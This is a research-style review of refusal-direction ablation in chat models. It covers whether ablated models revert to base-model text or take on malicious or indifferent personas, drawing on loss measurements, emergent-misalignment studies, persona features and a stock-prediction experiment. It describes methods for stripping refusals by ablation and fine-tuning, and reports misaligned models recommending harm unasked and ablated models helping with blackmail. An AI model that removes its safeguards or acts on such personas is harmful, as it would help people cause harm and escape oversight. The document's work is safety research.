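Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave it and computes the negative natural logarithm, and the loss is the average over all tokens:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

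If ablation returned a chat model to its base, the loss should rise on the chat model's own answers and fall on web text. It should rise on the answers because the model would assign lower probability to the polite openings and lists that chat training had promoted. It should fall on web text because pre-training optimises a base model to predict such text, and chat training usually makes the model somewhat worse at this. General damage would raise both losses, so the loss on web text distinguishes damage from a return to the base.

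Arditi and colleagues report both losses for Llama-3 8B. For the first, they had the unmodified model answer 100 harmless instructions and measured how well each version of the model predicted those answers. The perplexities below are conversions of their losses.

| Text scored | Version of Llama-3 8B | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model's own answers | Unmodified | 0.195 | 1.22 |
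| Unmodified model's own answers | Ablated | 0.213 | 1.24 |
| Unmodified model's own answers | Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 0.273 | 1.31 |
| Unmodified model's own answers | Direction subtracted | 0.441 | 1.55 |
| Web text | Unmodified | 2.348 | 10.46 |
| Web text | Ablated | 2.362 | 10.61 |

If ablation made the model revert to base-model text, loss should rise on the model's own answers and fall on web text. Instead, loss rose on both, by 0.018 on the model's own answers and 0.014 on web text. Both increases are small, at less than 2% in perplexity. The pattern looks like very slight damage to an otherwise unchanged model, which is consistent with the near-identical harmless answers that the researchers printed.

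Arditi and colleagues don't report losses for base models, but the ranks from Lin and colleagues allow a rough guess at how far the first loss would have risen in a full return to the base model. In their Llama-2 data, 7.8% of the chat model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. If a base model gave each of these tokens a probability of 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, each would have a loss of about 3, and together they would contribute about 0.23 to the average. That is roughly 13 times the rise that Arditi and colleagues measured. The guess mixes two generations of Llama and relies on an invented probability, but the gap is wide enough to make a full return on harmless prompts unlikely.

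### Subtraction and fine-tuning as comparisons

The other two rows in the table show that the own-answer test can detect a change. Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from the activations raised the loss by 0.246. Ablation instead removes whatever amount is present.

The difference between ablation and subtraction matters most for harmless prompts. If activations along the direction were 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones (invented numbers), ablation would set both to 0, moving the harmless activations by only 1. Subtracting 4 would bring the harmful activations down to 1 but push the harmless ones to −3, a value that may never have occurred in training. The own-answer test uses harmless instructions, the prompts on which subtraction is most likely to push activations outside their normal range. The higher loss therefore probably reflects those abnormal activations, and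 it isn't evidence that the model has returned to its base.

Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 243 harmful examples to stop it from refusing. Its refusal and safety scores nearly matched the ablated model's, but fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.078, more than four times as much as ablation did. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's usual responses to harmless prompts more than ablation did.

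A higher loss shows that a model's style has changed, but it does not identify the new style. The fine-tuned model may have learned the style of another assistant, the one that wrote its training answers. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmful examples changes a chat model's predictions most over the first few tokens, so some of the increase in loss could come from a different way of opening an answer.

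All of these losses measure how well each version predicts the unmodified model's answers to harmless instructions. The refusal direction is barely active on such prompts, so removing it should change little. The results are evidence against the idea that ablation turns a chat model into a base model in general. They don't rule out a more limited reversion that happens only on requests the model would otherwise have refused, which are the requests this report is about.

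### Base models also refuse

Recognising a limited reversion requires knowing how base models respond to harmful requests. Lin and colleagues note that base models may respond to requests of any kind by repeating the question, adding background, inventing further questions or answering less coherently than a chat model. In tests by Qi and colleagues, most base-model responses to harmful requests were harmful, but 31.4% of Llama-2 7B's and 14.6% of Gemma 7B's were not. The figures alone don't show whether the harmless responses were refusals, repeated questions or nonsense.

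Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that some base models refuse harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had stated. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of the usual refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

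Refusals from Qwen and Gemma often read like a chat model's, but LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened refusal in LLaMA 1 with a direction from its own activations, it often produced what they call an "incompetent refusal", a statement that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. A person on a web forum might well reply this way, and their best guess is that the internet contains a great many such replies.

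The models may have learned some of their more polished refusals from chat-model output in their training data. LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 does not and may include ChatGPT's output. Readers of the post pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's training data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, includes instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. Kissane and colleagues then tested Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt was a bare dialogue, and all of them when the prompt first described the assistant as helpful and polite. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on exact refusal rates because small changes to a prompt can alter them considerably.

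Some developers now teach refusal during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, then adding these to the pre-training data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds passages of safety reflection during pre-training, which cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01% before any fine-tuning.

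If ablation returned a chat model to its base-model behavior, it would therefore produce a mixture of harmful answers, extra questions, blunt refusals and, in newer models, courteous refusals. But ablated Llama-3 8B used a refusal phrase in only one of 100 responses, much lower than any of the base-model rates above. Ablation may also remove the base model's own tendency to refuse, since Kissane and colleagues found that the refusal direction works in two of their three base models. The reversion hypothesis would then be that an ablated chat model writes like an ablated base model. This claim is reasonable but harder to test, because compliance is no longer evidence for or against it.

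Newer pre-training data also makes "base-model text" harder to define. A base model trained on thousands of polite dialogues with an assistant may write like an assistant by default. The register of an answer to a harmful request would then be weak evidence of whether chat training had survived.

### Scoring the harmful answers themselves

A more direct test would take the harmful answers that an ablated model has written and compare their probability under two other models, the unmodified chat model and the base model. Neither has to write anything harmful, because each only assigns probabilities to a finished text. For each answer, one would subtract the chat model's loss from the base model's:

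difference = base model's loss − unmodified chat model's loss

The answer is more typical of the chat model if the difference is positive, and of the base model if it is negative. Arditi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Scoring the whole answer would be misleading. The unmodified chat model would have refused, so it gives a very low probability to any opening that complies, even an assistant-like one such as "Here is the letter". Qi and colleagues found that a chat model's loss on harmful examples was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The table below illustrates the effect with invented numbers for a 100-token answer.

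| Part of the answer | Chat model's loss | Base model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens | 8.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Remaining 95 tokens | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| All 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.11 |

After the first five tokens of the answer, the chat model predicts the text better than the base model does, so the remaining 95 tokens are closer to the chat model's style. The base model scores better over the whole answer, which suggests a return to base-model text, but only because the chat model gave a high probability to an apology in the first five tokens. Those tokens measure whether the model refused, which is already known, so scoring should begin after them. Researchers should either fix the cut-off in advance or report the result for several cut-offs.

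Leaving out the opening makes the test less sensitive, because the opening is also where an assistant's manner is most distinctive. The two models' predictions grow more alike later in the answer, since the base model tends to continue in the style of the assistant-like opening, as Lyu and colleagues describe. Even an answer from an intact assistant might show only a small positive difference, so the test would need many answers and some texts of known origin for comparison. Harmless answers from the unmodified model would show how an intact assistant scores, and harmful answers from the base model, with and without ablation, would show how a return to the base scores. All of them should be generated with the same method of choosing tokens, because text made by always choosing the most probable token is easier for any model to predict.

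The choice of requests also affects the result. A tabloid article may be more probable under the base model simply because base models are trained on many newspapers, whether or not the ablated model has returned to base-model text. Requests for advice avoid this problem because they don't ask for a particular kind of text.

In models with deeper safety training, no cut-off would be enough. If training has suppressed harmful content up to position 100, as in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the unmodified chat model will give harmful words a low probability throughout the answer, and the score will favour the base model for reasons unrelated to register. One remedy would be to score only layout and structure tokens, such as list markers, headings and connecting words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* found that base and chat models still differ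 later in a response largely on these tokens, and they carry little information about whether the advice is harmful.

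## Comparison with models that take on a malicious persona

Comparing an answer's probability under a chat model and under its base model shows only which model's writing the answer resembles more. An ablated model could write like neither, for example by keeping a chat model's fluency and layout while writing as a character who wishes people harm. Researchers have trained models that write as such characters and have studied their answers and activations, so we can compare ablated models with them.

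### Why losing refusal might change the character

Marks and colleagues offer a general account of how training changes the Assistant. Training a model on a prompt and a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response to that prompt. Someone who quietly puts security holes in other people's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant and may well be malicious, so training on such code makes malice more likely in every conversation. The same reasoning also applies to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and later stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century.

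This account can be extended to refusal. Conscientious people don't write blackmail letters for strangers, and pre-training text contains many descriptions of the people who do. If the Assistant complies with such a request, that is evidence that it has other traits of a blackmailer's accomplice, such as contempt for the victim. On this view, refusal follows from the Assistant's concern for other people, so a model that no longer refuses should sound different even when answering harmless requests.

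But some people who aren't malicious also comply with harmful requests. The table below compares three characters, using invented numbers. A decent assistant would write a blackmail letter on request 1% of the time, while an obliging assistant without scruples and a malicious one would each do so 90% of the time. Their chances of hiding a security hole in code without being asked are 0.1%, 1% and 50%, respectively. Each character's new share is its starting share multiplied by the relevant chance, divided by the sum of these products for all three characters.

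| Character | Starting share | After writing a blackmail letter on request | After hiding a security hole unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| Obliging, without scruples | 8% | 73% | 7% |
| Malicious | 2% | 18% | 85% |

When a model complies with a harmful request, a malicious persona and a merely obliging one both become nine times as likely as before. This gives some support to the view that the model has taken on a malicious persona, but the obliging persona was more likely to begin with and remains so. Only harm that nobody requested clearly favors the malicious persona.

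Training experiments show the same difference. Marks and colleagues report that training a model on insecure code no longer makes it broadly misaligned if the user's prompts explicitly request such code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully. Users also request nearly all of the harmful answers that ablated models give.

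### What the account predicts for an edit to activations

Ablation doesn't train the model on new responses, so there are no examples that could lead it to adopt a new character. Marks and colleagues' account can still be applied to ablation, but its prediction depends on what the refusal direction represents.

Editing a model's activations can change the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers injected features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm, and the Assistant then showed those traits. If the refusal direction carries something like a conscience, deleting it should also change the character. If it carries the recognition that a request is dangerous, the character could stay the same, and the Assistant would help because it didn't recognize the danger.

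A third possibility comes from Marks and colleagues' discussion of adversarial strings, near-gibberish that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Gibberish seems unlikely to make the model infer that the Assistant is a worse person. They suggest that the strings instead exploit bugs in the model and distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk would change how a character behaves. Ablation might work the same way, leaving a recognizable assistant with some incongruities. The ablated Qwen 72B, for example, refused and then outlined what the user wanted.

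Even then, a malicious character could develop later in the answer. Once a response begins compliantly, the model continues it as the words of an Assistant who is complying. Each further sentence of harmful advice adds evidence about that Assistant's character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work which found that a narrow set of bad examples in the prompt can produce broad misalignment without any training. An ablated model's own harmful answers could act as such examples. If so, the malice should grow over a long conversation, and the short single answers that researchers have published would not show it.

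### The model trained to accept harmful requests

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) compared a malicious model with one that was merely compliant. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and didn't disclose it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the unmodified GPT-4o's.

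Vetter and colleagues ask the model the same eight questions 30 times each, which makes 240 answers. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition would be useful for testing ablated models, since some of them produce gibberish that might otherwise count as misaligned.

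For the control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on mostly harmless conversations, plus about 2% in which the assistant complied with harmful requests. This copy accepted harmful requests far more often than the insecure-code model but seldom gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, although it recommended harm without being asked.

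The control therefore shows that a model can lose most of its refusals without becoming malicious, and can also become malicious while keeping most of them. If helping with harm were enough to make the Assistant malicious, the compliant copy should have been the worse of the two on the open questions, but it was not.

This is the best evidence against expecting malice from an ablated model, but it comes from the compliant copy, which was not ablated. That copy may have kept its manner because its training included many ordinary assistant replies, along with harmful examples that also showed how a compliant assistant talks. Ablation provides no examples of how to answer, so any courtesy that remains must come from the earlier chat training.

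The compliant copy may still detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, whereas an ablated model may answer because it doesn't detect the harm.

Loss measurements on Llama-3 8B suggest that ablation disturbs a model's usual answers less than training on harmful examples does. If such training rarely produces malice, one would expect ablation to produce it even less often. However, this comparison involves different models, and size may matter. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, note that prior research has found larger models more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Researchers have mostly published answers from small ablated models, so even if those answers show no malice, answers from larger ones might.

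### A malicious persona in the activations

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside a misaligned model. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a mocking tone or a mention of medicine.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied this method to GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, several "misaligned persona" features became more active in copies of the model that had become misaligned. The most influential, the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Strengthening this feature made misaligned behavior more common, and weakening it made the behavior rarer. The malicious character therefore seems to draw on something the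 model learned before chat training, which supports the view that narrow training selects an existing character.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained two copies of each model on advice from the same field, which was medicine, law or security. One copy learned from sound advice and the other from subtly harmful advice. For each feature i, they computed

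Δᵢ = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy

over 44 prompts. Because both copies learned about the same field, changes due to the subject matter largely cancel. Between 17% and 35% of the misaligned copies' answers to the open questions were misaligned, or 40 to 84 of the 240. The aligned copies never gave more than one such answer.

Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in the misaligned copies. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment, and the researchers sorted them by hand, so this pattern depends partly on their judgment. However, it appeared in all four models.

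The suppressed features are the best internal evidence for the character view, because refusal weakened along with empathy and the assistant's identity, as though all of them belonged to one character. But this doesn't show that losing refusal causes the other losses, because training on harmful advice could weaken each of them separately. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model became malicious but went on refusing, so malice and the loss of refusal don't always occur together.

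Vetter and colleagues then strengthened individual features in the aligned models to test whether they cause misalignment. About a fifth of the features they had selected produced misaligned answers. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced them in 62% of cases, well above the rate from training. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Their average best rates in three of the models were between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Evidently, disturbing a model's activations does not by itself make it malicious. Ablating the refusal direction would do so only if that direction were connected with particular features.

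The effect also works in reverse. Weakening a harmful feature reduced the misalignment rate of some misaligned models to about 1%, and strengthening suppressed safety features was similarly effective. The nearest equivalent to ablation would be suppressing refusal or assistant-identity features in a healthy model, but the experiments did not test whether this makes the model malicious. In healthy models, the researchers only strengthened the features associated with misalignment.

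Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies directions in a model's activity that control character traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and it does not need a sparse autoencoder to find them. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all raise or lower the activity along these directions. The "evil" direction can be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so an ablated model could in principle acquire one of these narrower traits without the others.

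Researchers disagree about whether all misaligned models share a direction. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the directions from different kinds of training converged. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this. Directions from models trained on advice or general chat closely resembled one another but had little in common with directions from models trained on code, and some pointed partly the opposite way. The researchers also tested a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct that had become misaligned by training on bad medical advice. Deleting its own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, while deleting the direction from a copy trained on insecure code made it more misaligned.

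A study that compared the refusal direction with only one malicious direction could therefore be misleading. For example, a small overlap with the insecure-code direction would be weak evidence about the overlap with the direction found in models trained on bad advice. The comparison would need several malicious directions, preferably all from the same chat model.

### How a malicious persona sounds

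When Vetter and colleagues strengthened the strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B, its answers took the voice of a self-described "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language. Other features produced quite different voices. On the same prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 9B produced a megalomaniac's declarations, another produced rigid moralizing about gender, and a third produced calls to collective action. The answers shared a pursuit of power and control and treated ethical limits as obstacles.

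No single tone therefore shows that an answer is malicious, and malicious answers can have some of the usual signs of an assistant. A "harmful assistant" still calls itself an assistant. Gemma 3 27B also sometimes added a disclaimer that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical, much as the ablated Qwen3-8B labeled its blackmail guide. Disclaimers and self-descriptions are weaker evidence of good intentions than they first appear. The malicious answers are distinctive because they recommend domination or cruelty in reply to questions that didn't call for either.

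Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned. When a language model rewrote the same material as instructions and responses, training on the result did change the models' behavior. Either the question-and-answer structure or the model-written phrasing seems to matter. Chat models may therefore produce malicious text more readily when replying to a user than when writing a villain's story.

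In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model moves away from the Assistant without moving towards any villain. They compared a model's activations while it played many characters. The main direction of variation ran from the Assistant and similar helpful professionals to very different characters. When they pushed models away from the Assistant's end, the models became more likely to identify as someone else. Strong pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech.

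If ablation pushed a model along this axis, we would expect its identity to change and its prose to become theatrical well before it produced carefully malicious text. The few published completions show neither change, and two of them still refer to the writer as an AI language model or an assistant.

The axis also exists in base models, where Marks and colleagues note that it seems to represent helpful human characters. A model that stays near the Assistant's end may therefore not have kept its chat training. Certain conversations, especially emotional ones, can also make an unmodified model drift away from that end. Researchers would need to compare a long and disturbing conversation with an ablated model to a matching one with the unmodified model, because otherwise they might attribute ordinary drift to the ablation.

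### The untested case

As of October 2026, no study seems to have tested an ablated chat model on Betley and colleagues' open questions or measured how much the refusal direction overlaps with known persona directions. The closest published result comes from removing refusal by training.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests about one subject, then tested them on others. Refusals on the chosen subject fell substantially, but the models were also prone to emergent misalignment on other subjects. Misalignment spread noticeably more between subjects whose internal representations overlapped more. Adding training examples from the affected subjects largely prevented the spread while keeping refusals low on the chosen subject.

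The study measures misalignment by a fall in refusals on other subjects, which can happen without malice. A model that stops refusing requests about fraud after losing its refusals about hacking has become more compliant, as one would expect if a common mechanism handles refusal for both subjects. The result is therefore good evidence that refusals on different subjects are connected, but weak evidence that they are connected with the Assistant's goodwill.

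The geometry of ablation shows what a direct measurement would need to cover. Let p be a persona direction of length 1, and let r be the refusal direction, as before. After ablation, an activation's reading along p is

p·x' = p·x − (p·r)(r·x)

The change in the malicious reading depends on the overlap between the two directions, p·r, and on how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction, r·x. As an invented example, suppose that the malicious direction points slightly away from refusal, so that p·r = −0.2. This would make sense if misalignment and refusal tend to move in opposite directions, as they did in the models that Vetter and colleagues trained. Ablation would then raise the malicious reading by 1 on a harmful request where r·x is 5, but by only 0.2 on a harmless question where r·x is 1. The formula covers only the immediate effect at one layer, but the example shows that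 ablation could make a model more malicious mainly on harmful requests.

The open questions are mostly harmless, so a good score on them wouldn't rule out such an effect. Researchers would also have to check whether the answers to harmful requests show ill will beyond what the user asked for, such as insulting someone in the framing text or suggesting another victim.

Even so, the open questions would be an easy and useful first test. An unmodified model gives almost no misaligned answers, so a small increase would be visible. If an ablated model gave no misaligned answers in 240 trials, with 30 answers to each of eight questions, its true rate would probably be below about 1.25%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. The rule assumes independent answers, but answers to the same question are likely to resemble one another. Adding questions would therefore help more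 than collecting more answers to the same eight.

### An indifferent character

Ablation might change a model's character by making it indifferent to what happens to people rather than malicious. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarizes a TechCrunch report in which Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens ablated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The summary gives no examples of the models' outputs, so the comparison is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Still, a search for malice would miss an indifferent character, which has no reason to volunteer cruelty.

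Another description seems to conflict with it. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research center supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that some ablated models have a "bubbly persona". He describes a model responding along the lines of "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". He mainly worries that such encouragement could lead an isolated person further towards violence.

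The enthusiasm could come from an ordinary assistant. Chat models often praise a user's plan before helping with it, and an ablated model that no longer detects danger might praise a plan to build a bomb as it would any other plan. The enthusiasm could equally come from an indifferent character that only acts friendly. Psychologists often describe people with sociopathic traits as charming, so a cheerful tone doesn't help us choose between these explanations. The remark is also an anecdote about some models, and Hunter may have been paraphrasing. Still, it shows that a harmful answer can encourage the user in the tone of a friendly assistant, without any sign of ill will.

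To tell an indifferent character from an ordinary assistant that no longer refuses, researchers would need situations in which a considerate assistant would show concern in some way other than refusing. For example, a user might ask for help with a packing list and mention that they haven't slept for four days. Both characters would write the list, but only the considerate assistant would be likely to comment on the lack of sleep. The table gives more examples of how the two might differ.

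| Situation | Ordinary assistant without refusal | Indifferent character | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a packing list and mentions four nights without sleep | Writes the list and asks about the sleep | Writes the list | Encourages the user to stay awake |
| The user asks for the cheaper of two repairs, and the cheaper one endangers a neighbor | Points out the danger | Recommends the cheaper repair | Recommends it because of the danger |
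| The user asks for a threatening letter | Writes the letter | Writes the letter | Writes the letter and may suggest another victim |

The last row shows the same behavior for both non-malicious characters, so collections of harmful requests, which make up most of the tests on ablated models, are poorly suited to detecting indifference. Even a warning added to the letter may be only a convention.

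Vetter and colleagues found that features for crisis response and empathetic language weakened in misaligned models. Researchers could check whether ablation also weakens these features on prompts like the one about sleep. If it did, that would support the view that the model is indifferent to the user, particularly if its answers also stopped mentioning the user's welfare. If the features stayed active and the answers still expressed concern, the better explanation would be that the model is still acting as the ordinary assistant.

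An ablated model might also recommend the repair that endangers the neighbor, without mentioning the danger, because it failed to notice it. To check, researchers could ask the model separately how risky each repair is. A model that rates the risk correctly but doesn't mention it when giving advice is behaving indifferently, while one that rates the dangerous repair as safe has lost some of its ability to recognize harm. The separate question may draw the model's attention to the risk, so the test would work better if some prompts stated the danger openly.

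A simpler approach is to ask the model about itself. Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and had the models rate themselves on scales such as good or evil and trusted or feared. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 in the unmodified models to 0.53 in the misaligned ones. Across 15 models, self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers.

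An ablated model that rated itself as harmless while helping with blackmail would at least not be describing itself as a villain. But the questions in this study would need some revision to detect indifference. One question is about what the model prefers if its actions might cause harm, and the misaligned option is "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". An indifferent character would accept harm and a malicious one might increase it, so both would choose that option. Separate options for accepting harm and increasing it would distinguish the two characters.

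Self-ratings can also be too favorable. Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the trivia models on correct answers. The models then rated their own harmfulness at only 0.14 on average, but their answers still scored 0.43. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. Still, a model's description of itself can evidently improve faster than its behavior. An ablated model might likewise keep saying that it is a helpful and harmless assistant because its chat training taught it to, even if its advice shows no concern for the people affected.

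## Behaviour on tasks that give no reason to refuse

A model can learn how to describe itself, so its choices in ordinary work may be better evidence of its character than its self-ratings. If ablation removes only refusal, the ablated model should make the same choices, in the same tone, on any task the unmodified model would never refuse. Llama-3 8B gave near-identical answers to harmless requests with and without ablation, which fits this prediction, but those requests asked for facts and a short summary, which leave little room for judgment. Tasks that require a decision under uncertainty, or that invite the model to agree with something false, are a harder test.

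If ablation changes a model's behaviour on a task that gives no reason to refuse, it hasn't necessarily damaged something unrelated to refusal. Activations can presumably have a moderate component along the refusal direction without the model refusing. If that component makes the model more careful, ablation would make it less careful. Alternatively, the direction may overlap with features for something else, such as optimism, in which case ablation would change behaviour on harmless tasks without reducing caution.

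### Predictions about the stock market

Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which language models play the staff. Some models write briefs about a company, others debate its prospects, and the research director then predicts whether its share price will rise or fall over the coming week. For his July 2026 study, Fafuła saved the briefs and debates on 60 companies over 18 weeks. He gave the same briefs and debates to every model he tested as research director, so only that model varied.

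Fafuła had one model from the Gemma 4 family and one from the Qwen3 family predict weekly share prices, each in an unmodified and an ablated version. Each of the four versions made every prediction five times, for 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in all. The unmodified versions never refused. Fafuła chose this task because weekly share prices are so close to random that no model is likely to predict them well. If two models are given the same evidence and one consistently makes more optimistic predictions, the difference must come from bias, since neither has much skill at the task.

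Each reply also included a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence "confession" stating the truth that counts against the decision. The confession is the most useful part for studying register because it requires self-criticism in the model's own words. The table shows how the ablated models differed from the unmodified ones.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
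| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered, confirmed |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 | Exploratory |
| Concessive words per 100 words of confession | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
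| Share choosing the one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

Fafuła registered three predictions before he collected the data, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. The ablated Gemma made about 660 more optimistic predictions than the unmodified one, and the ablated Qwen about 400 more. Both versions of each model read the same evidence, so the market's 15.4% rise over the period does not by itself explain the difference. The ablated models were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. This optimism did not improve investment performance, as the ablated Gemma's predictions earned more than the unmodified model's in rising weeks but lost more in falling ones.

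Fafuła's second prediction was that ablated models would give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Almost no answers from any model had confidence that low, so he could not test the prediction properly. After seeing the data, he raised the limit to 0.60. At that limit, 30% of the ablated Gemma's answers were low-confidence, compared with 16% of the unmodified model's, which is the opposite of what he had predicted.

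The third prediction was that ablated models would express less doubt in their confessions. Fafuła had promised to fix his list of doubt words before the run but wrote it afterwards, so he treats the result as exploratory. Choosing the words after the answers exist makes it easy to favor those whose frequency differs. He reports that the result depends on which words are counted. Explicit words for risk and uncertainty became rarer in both families, while concessive words such as "although" and "despite" became more common. With the two lists combined, the rate rose in Gemma, from 4.47 to 4.90, and fell in Qwen, from 4.74 to 3.57.

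Longer sentences could explain part of the fall in uncertainty words, because adding other words to a sentence lowers the rate per 100 words. In Gemma, four extra words would account for the whole fall if the average confession had started at about 12 words. In Qwen, the extra words would account for it only if the average had started at four or five words, which is implausibly short for a sentence. The change in wording is therefore probably real in Qwen but less certain in Gemma.

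A confession with fewer uncertainty words and more concessions would sound less like someone in doubt and more like someone who has decided and is granting the other side a point. Ablation changed how the models talked about doubt, but it did not make their decisions any firmer. When a model made the same prediction five times, it nearly always chose the same answer each time, and it was equally consistent before and after ablation.

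The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Fafuła argues that if ablation simply made models less inhibited, both would have become more confident, but Qwen's confidence rose and Gemma's fell. Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, however. The fall is statistically significant, but it is fairer to say that only Qwen's confidence changed noticeably. Qwen also chose the shortest horizon about 95% of the time before ablation and only a little over half the time afterwards. This change is even odder, because it has no obvious connection with refusal, caution or character.

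### Two technical faults that looked like findings

When Fafuła compared unquantized models, the ablated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the unmodified one. Fafuła's earlier pilot study had reported that ablation removed a model's doubt, because low-confidence answers disappeared. But the pilot's unmodified and ablated models had been quantized (stored with fewer digits per weight to save memory) by different programs, and one also had a patched chat template. The pilot models gave inconsistent answers over five attempts in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% for the unquantized models.

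A second fault appeared in the main study. The publisher of the ablated Gemma had included an outdated chat template, which garbled the system prompt by wrapping it in stray brackets and replacing its line breaks with code. As a result, the ablated and unmodified models received different prompts. Fafuła noticed this only because he compared the number of tokens each model received. He discarded the run and collected all 5,400 predictions again with the correct template. The increase in optimism still appeared, and for the larger companies it was stronger than in the faulty run.

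Both faults could mislead anyone who studies register, since a garbled prompt may well change a model's tone. Anecdotes about cheerful or cold ablated models usually concern versions that hobbyists downloaded, and few people check the templates. Hunter described a "bubbly persona" to NPR, for example, but before attributing it to ablation, one would want to know that the unmodified model received exactly the same text.

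The corrected study has limits too, most of which Fafuła states himself. Both ablated models came from one publisher, which has not fully disclosed its method. All the prompts were in Polish, and the models answered all of them while playing a research director. The results therefore describe how ablation changed a character the Assistant was playing, and the Assistant's own manner may have changed differently or not at all.

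### Popular falsehoods

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested were less accurate on it after ablation, while changes in other benchmark scores were mostly small enough to be noise. The table lists the drops in TruthfulQA accuracy in percentage points.

| Family | Fall in TruthfulQA accuracy, from the smallest model to the largest |
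|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.6, 3.7, 2.5, 1.4 |
| Yi | 5.9, 3.5 |
| Gemma | 5.4, 2.4 |
| Llama-2 | 3.7, 1.4, 1.0 |
| Llama-3 | 3.4, 2.3 |

The average fall is small, about 3.2 points, but 13 falls out of 13 would be very unlikely if ablation had no consistent effect. The larger models in every family lost less.

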